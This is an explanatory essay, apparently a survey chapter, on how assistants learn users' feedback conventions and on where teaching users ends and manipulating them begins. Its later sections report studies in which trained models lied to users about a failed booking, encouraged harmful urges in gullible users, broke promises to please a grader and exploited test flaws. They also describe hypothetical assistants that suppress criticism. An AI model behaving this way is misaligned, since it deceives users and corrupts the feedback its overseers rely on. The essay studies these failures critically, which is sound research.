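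The network that assumed only consistency nevertheless predicted behaviour well. In new mazes, it predicted 72.4% of a flawless planner's moves, while the two more successful networks predicted 62–64%. It had the same problem as an assistant that correctly predicts Ben's and Carla's edits without inferring that they want different lengths.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about their results and recommend a middle ground between learning everything and assuming everything. With a flawless person, an exact model of planning collected 98.1% of the reward, against about 87% for the neural networks, so the networks' flexibility did more harm than good. Their averages are a little more favourable to learning, because the exact model fell to 8.7% when the person made random mistakes. But the people were simulated, and no new user supplies 8,000 examples. MIND MELD's calibration drives are a more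 realistic way to learn from tasks where the system already knows what the person wants, since 16 recordings were enough once it had learned from other people.

If the assistant knows a person's bias, the bias can help it infer what they prefer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the move reveals nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the preference. Similarly, if the assistant knows that a user praises only good drafts, it can learn a lot when that user says nothing.

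### When the true convention is not on the list

Every assistant works with a limited list of conventions, so it helps to know which wrong assumptions do the least harm. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared two assumptions a robot can make about a person. A literal person simply does the task, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach the robot something.

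Suppose a robot has to infer whether it may walk on the grass, given that the pavement is always allowed. It observes someone take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes the pavement half the time, so a robot that assumes a literal person and starts with even odds should lower its probability that the grass is allowed from one in two to one in three. If the grass were allowed, a pedagogic person would have walked on it to show this. A robot that assumes a pedagogic person therefore rules the grass out, even though the person may have taken the pavement for no particular reason.

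Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person, who just does the task. They first show that, with a literal robot, a person who adapts their teaching to it gets results at least as good as a literal person does. They then show that the pedagogic robot cannot do better than the literal robot with a literal person, because the literal robot has the correct model of that person.

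The theorem compares the final results of the two mismatches, which also depend on how informative the person is. So it does not prove that the literal robot loses less through its mistake. A literal robot might waste much of the information a skilled teacher gives and still get the better result, because the teacher gave so much.

Data from real people gave stronger support. Sixty Mechanical Turk workers moved through a grid of tiles in three colours, where each colour was either safe or lost them points, and a robot had to infer which colours were safe. Some workers earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The literal robot even did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people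 who were trying to teach, though not significantly. Milli and Dragan found evidence that this happened because people varied in how pedagogic they were.

Assuming that a teacher is helpful can still improve learning. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, asked people to teach a map of good and bad squares by repeatedly choosing the most helpful of ten arrows. A learner that also used the nine unchosen arrows as evidence learned significantly more than one that used only the chosen arrow. The advantage disappeared when a program picked the arrows at random, probably because the learner treated meaningless choices as informative. Sumers and colleagues' pragmatic rules, which used what a teacher left out as evidence, also outperformed their literal rules.

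The literal reading is not always best, but it is the safer default with a stranger. An email assistant can take "fine" as mild approval until other evidence suggests that the user avoided "great" on purpose. Chat users are also less likely to be teaching deliberately than the people in these experiments, whom the researchers had asked to teach.

An assistant might also notice that none of its hypotheses fits. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) give the example of someone who keeps pushing a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. If the robot's model doesn't include distance from the table, it will attribute the pushes to something the model does include and infer the wrong preference.

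Most systems fix β, the reliability number in the Boltzmann model, in advance. Their solution infers it together with what the person wants. If β is low under every hypothesis, the person's behaviour looks almost random, which suggests that something is missing from the list of hypotheses. The robot can then learn less from that person's corrections.

Suppose the email assistant assumes its user cares only about length, when the user actually cares about whether the new delivery date comes first. In six choices between a shorter and a longer draft, the user picks the shorter one four times. If β is fixed at 3 and the drafts differ in value by one unit, the assistant assigns a 99.8% probability to the user preferring short emails. Now suppose it starts by treating β = 3 and β = 0 as equally likely, where β = 0 means that length has no effect on the choices. After the same six choices, it assigns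 a 94% probability to β = 0 and only a 53% probability to the user preferring short emails.

This safeguard takes little effort, and an assistant could apply it to conventions as well as preferences. But Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong hypothesis may explain the person's first few signals quite well, so the robot treats the remaining mismatch as slight noise. The longer the list of hypotheses, the more likely it is to contain a false one that fits. With enough varied input, no false hypothesis would explain everything, but a new user has not supplied much.

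A low β is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the user is careless or that the assistant's list of hypotheses is missing the right one. The assistant should wait for more data if the user is careless, but more data will not fix the list until someone adds the missing hypothesis. β would not have helped in the silence example, because the false explanation predicted the three silences exactly as well as the true one.

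### When the convention changes partway through

Most people in the dog-training studies kept one strategy for a session, but some changed it on purpose. One of Loftin and colleagues' participants ignored early mistakes because the dog was new to the task, and rewarded each success up to five times. Later, the participant started punishing mistakes because the dog should have known better by then. As silence after mistakes became rare, silence gradually became a sign of success.

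Earlier evidence makes the assistant slow to notice when a user changes how they give feedback. Suppose it has written 20 short delivery emails that it knows were right, and the user praised 17 and ignored three. Each praise favours a reward-focused user over a punishment-focused one by 9 to 1, so the assistant becomes almost certain that the user is reward-focused. Then the user stops giving praise and comments only on mistakes. Each silence after a right email shifts the odds back by a factor of 6.1, so it takes 18 silences to return to even odds. Until then, the assistant will misread the user's silence on new tasks. If it starts writing invoice reminders, for example, it will take silence as a sign that the reminders are wrong.

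One remedy is to give older evidence less weight. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest adding a forgetting factor for people whose way of teaching changes, though they did not test it. If the assistant reduced the weight of its earlier evidence by 10% after each email, about six silences would be enough in this example instead of 18. But it could never learn much more about a user whose habits stay the same than it could from the last ten or so emails. If a user rarely gives a recognisable signal, reducing the weight according to elapsed time might remove evidence faster than it arrives. It would make more sense to reduce the weight only when new signals start to differ from the assistant's predictions.

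Stored conclusions about preferences go out of date in the same way, as the notes of Liang and colleagues' household robot did. A stored convention about how a user gives feedback could do more damage, because the assistant uses it to interpret every later signal, including those that should correct it.

### Limiting the damage

The most direct protection is for the assistant to consider several conventions. In the silence example, it then can't become surer about the emails from silence alone than it is about what silence means. Suppose it thinks the user is as likely to be reward-focused as punishment-focused. After three silences, the probability that long emails are right is still 50%, compared with 99.6% for the assistant that assumed a punishment-focused user. If it starts out 80% sure that the user is reward-focused, the three silences make it 80% sure that long emails are wrong.

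Losey and O'Malley tested this approach in simulations. In one, a person points to a short screw, and a robot has to sort the rest into short and long. Some people point to the longest screw they would still call short, which nearly reveals the dividing line, while others point to any short screw at random. A robot that assigned a probability to each habit and updated those probabilities made fewer errors than one that assumed a single habit for everyone. Even when 90% of people pointed near the dividing line and the robot started with equal probabilities, it eventually performed as well as a robot that was given each person's habit. A robot that considered both habits but never updated their probabilities did worse than one that assumed everyone had the more common habit.

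In a larger test, simulated people demonstrated routes across a grid, differing in how strongly they favoured squares with high or low rewards. Inferring this tendency led to significantly better routes than assuming either extreme. However, Losey and O'Malley did not compare it with the middle assumption, that people have no such tendency, which would probably have been the strongest fixed guess. The method also coped with people who made some moves at random, which its model did not account for. But random moves partly cancel out, whereas a real convention missing from the list would push the robot in the same wrong direction each time.

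Milli and Dragan tried estimating how pedagogic each person was instead of treating everyone alike, and it made no difference to how well the robot inferred what people wanted. They also found that a model that predicts people better can lead to worse inferences. Considering several conventions mainly protects an assistant from false certainty, and may not improve its best guess.

An assistant can also ignore silence until it has enough praise and criticism to interpret it. This is safe but slow. It more than doubled the learning time with a reward-focused trainer in Loftin and colleagues' simulations. The delay seems worth accepting at the start, because the learner that guessed the wrong strategy usually never finished. But an assistant that ignores silence can still misread praise and criticism. In Loftin and colleagues' first volunteer study, the learner that ignored silence and treated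 praise and criticism as evidence about the right action learned the whole task in 53% of sessions. Another learner that ignored silence but averaged praise and criticism as if they were points did so in only 17%.

A third option is to limit how much any one signal can change the odds. If no silence could count for more than 2 to 1, three of them would produce odds of 8 to 1 instead of 232 to 1. Those odds are easier to correct, but ten silences would still produce odds of about 1,000 to 1 in the wrong direction, so a limit on each signal only delays the error. Limiting groups of signals that may share a cause would help more. If the user ignores three emails on one busy afternoon, the assistant should probably count that as one silence. Loftin and colleagues applied a similar limit to explicit feedback: their learners counted only the last signal after each action, so a trainer could correct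 a slip at once.

Finally, the assistant can show the user what it has concluded and let them change it. Only this remedy can supply a convention the assistant had never considered. It works best if the assistant also shows its evidence: "You didn't comment on my last three long emails, so I've assumed you like them." A user who sees only "prefers detailed emails" might accept it too easily, since the people in Wojtowicz and colleagues' film experiment confirmed statements that did not improve predictions of their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. The assistant should therefore keep checking a confirmed conclusion against later edits.

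A correction is much more useful if the assistant has kept the original signals. The simpler version of Loftin and colleagues' algorithm stores only its current probabilities, so unlike I-SABL, it cannot reinterpret an old silence. If the user says "I only comment when I like something", an assistant with the full record can change its odds from 232 to 1 in favour of long emails to 232 to 1 against them, without any new feedback. An assistant that saved only its conclusion would have to delete it, and the user would need weeks to supply the same few signals again.

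## Influencing how users give feedback

Besides fitting its model to the user, the assistant can encourage the user to give feedback in the way the model already assumes. For example, a tooltip beside the edit box might read "I'll copy the length of your edit next time". Ben wants 150 words but usually stops cutting at 250, so the tooltip would give him a reason to cut to 150. The assistant would no longer need to work out whether he edits like Carla.

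People seem willing to adapt how they give feedback, as those training the Pac-Man player did when researchers told them what silence would mean. But an assistant that can get users to criticise more clearly can also discourage them from criticising.

### Teaching and manipulation

Teaching a user means telling them truthfully how the assistant will interpret their signals, so that they can choose signals that better express their judgement. Changing a user's signals is manipulation if the method would stop working if the user understood it. This definition of manipulation leaves out intention because training can produce manipulative behaviour that nobody planned.

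A method of teaching users to give feedback can be open and still be bad. After the teaching, a user's signals should depend on their judgement of the work at least as much as they did before. If a tooltip persuades someone, without deceiving them, to click "thumbs up" after every email just to close a window, the clicks no longer carry any information about the emails.

The tooltip about length counts as teaching, as long as the assistant does copy the length. It doesn't change Ben's opinion of the draft, and his edit now shows what he wants.

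### Training people to follow a convention

The best evidence that such teaching works comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. People compared pairs of short paths that a van took across a grid. In a simple version of the task, the van loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. A person could prefer the path that earned more points (its partial return) or the path that reflected better decisions (the one with less regret). If V* is the most the van could still earn from a square, then

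regret = V*(start) − (points earned + V*(end))

Suppose the van starts ten moves from its destination, so V* is 40. One path makes three moves away from the destination and picks up two coins, which earns −1 and leaves a V* of 37, so its regret is 4. The other path makes three moves towards the destination, which earns −3 and leaves a V* of 43, so its regret is zero. Someone judging by points prefers the detour and someone judging by decisions prefers the direct path, though both want the van to score as highly as possible.

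The researchers tried three ways to move people towards one rule or the other. They displayed each path's points or regret, trained people to calculate these, or changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows how often each rule correctly predicted people's choices.

| Method | Points rule, without → with | Decision rule, without → with |
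|---|---|---|
| Display the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers and training people had significant effects for both rules. When people switched to a new game, or when only the question changed, the effect was significant only for the points rule. People already leaned towards the decision rule, which left less room for improvement, and those trained to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate in the new game. The display experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only nine or ten.

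Displaying the numbers is impractical for an email assistant, because the assistant would already have to know the user's values. Changing the question is easy, but the effect can be hard to predict. In a game with random tunnels, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly moved people towards a rule the researchers had not intended.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that these methods change how people express preferences without changing the preferences themselves. All participants learned the same scoring system and had to pass a comprehension test. Each group's choices fitted its own target rule best, whereas a method that only helped people understand the scoring should have made their choices fit both rules better.

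This is convincing for the experiment, but the researchers had assigned the goal, so it doesn't show that people's own preferences would stay the same after months of such training. A survey after the training suggests a different risk, which is that people's choices sometimes hid what they thought. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people rated their agreement with the points rule at 4.2 on average, against 6.3 for the decision rule. They had followed a rule they only partly believed in, which also supports the claim that their preferences had not changed.

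The algorithm did not always learn better when people followed the rule more closely, either. It learned poorly from people trained on the points rule because, according to the researchers, choices of that kind are not enough to identify the goal. Similarly, if users could only approve or reject drafts, the assistant could interpret their feedback more easily but might never learn that Ben wants 150 words.

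### Showing the user what the assistant has learned

Showing people what the assistant has learned can also change how they teach. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019), 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. In one condition, the learner moved towards its predicted bin before receiving the answer.

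When the learner started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin, people who could see its guesses gave more examples from the outer ring, and the learner ended up more accurate. When the learner could not represent shape, people kept trying to teach it the shape rule, and its accuracy fell, but they judged more accurately how well it had learned that rule.

The researchers then tried the biased learner on a real robot, which looked towards the bin it predicted. They did not explain the gaze to the 17 participants. Nine worked out what it meant, while the others thought the robot was nodding or watching where an object came from. Only those nine gave more examples from the outer ring and ended up with a more accurate robot. Everyone had first taught the robot without the gaze, so practice could explain some of the improvement, but the other eight had the same practice and did not improve.

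An accurate display teaches users, because it influences their feedback by helping them understand the learner. For example, an email assistant could show "planned length: 250 words" while Ben edits, and he would see that he needs to cut further. If the display exaggerated how much the assistant had learned, it would be manipulation. Users would stop correcting the assistant too early, but only while they believed the display.

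### Distress and tedious forms

In some of Loftin and colleagues' Mechanical Turk studies, the cartoon dog cried out when the trainer punished it. With a 25-cent bonus for good results, 24% of sessions with the crying dog were reward-focused, compared with 14% with a silent dog. With a 75-cent bonus, the figures were 24% and 10%. The overall differences between the training conditions were not statistically significant, and the crying dog appeared in only 25 sessions with the smaller bonus and 46 with the larger one. The researchers also couldn't tell whether participants had heard the cry. They conclude that it influenced people's strategies, which is plausible, but their tests don't establish this.

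If the cry works this way, it is manipulation, because a trainer who knew the sound was a recording and the dog felt nothing would have no reason to hold back. A trainer who is fooled still thinks the action was wrong but no longer punishes it, so a learner that takes silence as approval would conclude that the action was right. A chat assistant could have the same effect by writing that it feels terrible whenever a user criticises it.

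An assistant can discourage criticism without appealing to the user's emotions, by making it tedious. Suppose half of an assistant's drafts are bad, and the user criticises 60% of the bad ones and none of the good ones. If silence counts as approval, the assistant appears to succeed 70% of the time. Now suppose the user has to fill in a five-part form to complain, and so criticises only 10% of the bad drafts. The apparent success rate rises to 95%, although the drafts are no better. Without the form, silence was 2.5 times as likely after a good draft as after a bad one; with it, silence is only about 1.1 times as likely.

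This is manipulation if the user doesn't know that the assistant counts every skipped form as praise. A user who knew would probably complete more forms, or object. Telling users would not solve the whole problem, though, because a busy user might still skip the form.

### Why a system gains by changing the signals

Let q be the share of drafts that are good, g the chance of a favourable signal after a good draft, and b the chance of one after a bad draft. A system that users score with their signals receives

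score = q × g + (1 − q) × b

Better work raises the score by raising q, but the score also rises if g or b does. In the example above, the form raised b from 0.4 to 0.9. To reach the same score through better work, the assistant would have to raise the share of good drafts from 50% to 92%. A training process that tried both interfaces and kept the one with the higher score would keep the form, without representing the idea of manipulation.

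In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this incentive on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. They repeatedly trained it to get a thumbs up from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described harmful urges and rewarded the model for encouraging them, so it learned to do so.

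Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the second test with only 2% of users rewarding it. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm with them and behaved properly with the rest. It could still tell the two groups apart when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

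This result is a concern for an assistant that infers feedback conventions. Such an assistant has to learn who praises readily, who rarely complains and who likes agreement, and a system trained for approval could use the same information to choose which users to target. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

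Two obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data, even at 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the trained model from lying, but that model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

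The experiments show that models can learn in training to find even a small group of users who reward bad behaviour, and the same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The results can't show how many real users would reward such behaviour, because the users were simulated and the researchers had designed some of them to do so. The researchers also cite a concurrent study with real annotators, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

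### Models that follow the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model pursues when a grader's approval and the intended goal conflict. It defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards to tell them apart.

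Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In a coding test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

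The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives results for two versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 also became more likely during training to follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers on matters of style, such as quotation marks. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed much less.

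Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests. That version shifted towards the grader's preferred way of writing lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results come from coding tasks with an automated grader, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The versions of o3 also lacked the safety training that a released model would have. But if a company trains an assistant on its users' reactions, each user acts as a grader. A reward-seeking assistant would then pursue the reaction itself and have a reason to influence the user whenever that was easier than improving the draft.

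The method might help detect this. A developer could train one copy of an email assistant to believe that silence counts as approval and another to believe that silence doesn't count as feedback. If only the first copy discouraged users from commenting, it would be doing so to get the approval signal.

### A rule against steering the conclusion

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, propose a formal safeguard for systems that learn their goal while acting on it. A learner's actions may affect what it finds out, but they must not change what it expects, on average, to conclude about the goal. If h is a full record of actions and observations, π is a policy and E[R | h] is the average goal the learner would infer from h, then the sum

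Σ P(h | π) × E[R | h]

must be the same for every policy. They call a learning process with this property unriggable.

The paper's main example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 and medicine 1. If the child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can get either answer by choosing which parent to ask. This makes the process riggable, and the child learns nothing from it.

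The tedious form shows how the rule separates teaching from manipulation. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 50% chance the user likes its new style. A user who likes it stays silent, while one who dislikes it criticises a draft 60% of the time without the form and 10% of the time with it. Assume for simplicity that a tooltip explaining how the assistant interprets silence would get every dissatisfied user to speak up.

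| What the assistant does | Chance of silence | Belief that the user likes the style, after silence | Expected belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 71% | 50% |
| Adds the tooltip and allows for it | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Adds the form but reads silence as before | 95% | 71% | 68% |
| Adds the form and allows for it | 95% | 53% | 50% |

Criticism always lowers the belief to zero, so the expected belief is the probability of silence multiplied by the belief after silence. The tooltip makes the assistant more certain in both directions without changing the expected belief. The form changes the expected belief only if the assistant ignores how the form affects the user. An assistant that accounts for this effect doesn't gain confidence by adding the form, and it learns less from each response.

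However, the rule works only for a system that aims for what it concludes the user wants. If the system is scored on how often the user stays silent, the form still raises its score from 70% to 95%.

A riggable learner may give up reward to reach the conclusion it prefers. The child would ask the mother even if doing so meant losing a point in either career, because 9 is still more than 1. A riggable learner may also avoid learning. In one simulation, both parents would have recommended medicine, but the learner asked neither. It stayed undecided and went for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 on average. By the correct standard it earned −0.1, when going straight for medicine would have earned 0.9. An email assistant could similarly avoid asking about length if it expected the answer to be hard to satisfy.

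A learner can still manipulate its goal when the learning process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program for which a coin toss decides both which side it plays and which side it should want to win. Before the toss, the program can reverse which goal each result assigns, but not which side it plays. Both goals remain equally likely, so the process is still unriggable, but the program can then get a perfect score by losing on purpose. Their stricter condition, called uninfluenceable, requires the goal to depend only on facts about the world that the learner's actions cannot change.

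They show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. In their example, the system is told to pursue the goal that someone would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the system on. The system can still write its own note, but that note is no evidence of what the person would have written. For emails, the equivalent would be estimating what feedback the user would have given through the original interface.

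The safeguard has a major drawback. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance. Users need to be able to tell an assistant that it has misunderstood how they give feedback, but a process fixed in advance might not allow corrections its designers did not foresee.

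### When helping means influencing

A broader objection is that a user's goal can change for good reasons. For example, a user might start to prefer shorter emails after an assistant mentions that clients often stop reading after the first paragraph. The assistant has influenced the user's preferences, but it has also been helpful. A tutor or a therapy chatbot that had no influence would be useless.

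Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They define influence as any difference between how a person's values develop with the system and how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. They compare eight possible objectives for a system whose user's values can change, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

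A system can aim to satisfy whatever the person values at each moment. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would enjoy them once he believed them. Showing him the first one scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. They list TAMER among the systems that implicitly use this kind of objective. Scoring the system by Bob's original values would prevent this, but it would also keep someone who started out with bad values from changing them. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent manipulation, since misleading headlines bring immediate reward.

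Their own proposal is to permit influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. In symbols,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

where θ is a possible state of the person's values and EU_θ is the expected value of the outcome by the standards of θ. Suppose the email user's own long emails, after counting the time they take, are worth 3 by the old standard and 1 by the new one. The assistant's short emails are worth 4 and 9. Both versions of the user prefer the assistant, so the influence is acceptable. If the old standard valued short emails at only 2, the rule would forbid the change, even if the new preference was better informed. When the versions disagree strongly, the only permitted policy may be to do nothing.

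A more modest reply is that an assistant can teach a feedback convention without changing what the user values. Ben's preference for 150 words is the same before and after he reads the tooltip, so he would welcome it at either point. This doesn't settle which lasting changes to a person's preferences are legitimate, but an assistant that teaches conventions only to get clearer edits can often avoid the question. Carroll and colleagues also note that people can help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of how to do so.

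Even for conventions, it is hard to say what the user would have done without any influence, because how people give feedback depends partly on the interface. Armstrong and colleagues' solution requires someone to choose a default policy, which in their simulations was to ask the mother. The designers of an email assistant would likewise have to choose a reference interface, perhaps a plain text box with criticism one click away, before starting any training that could reward the assistant for changing the interface.
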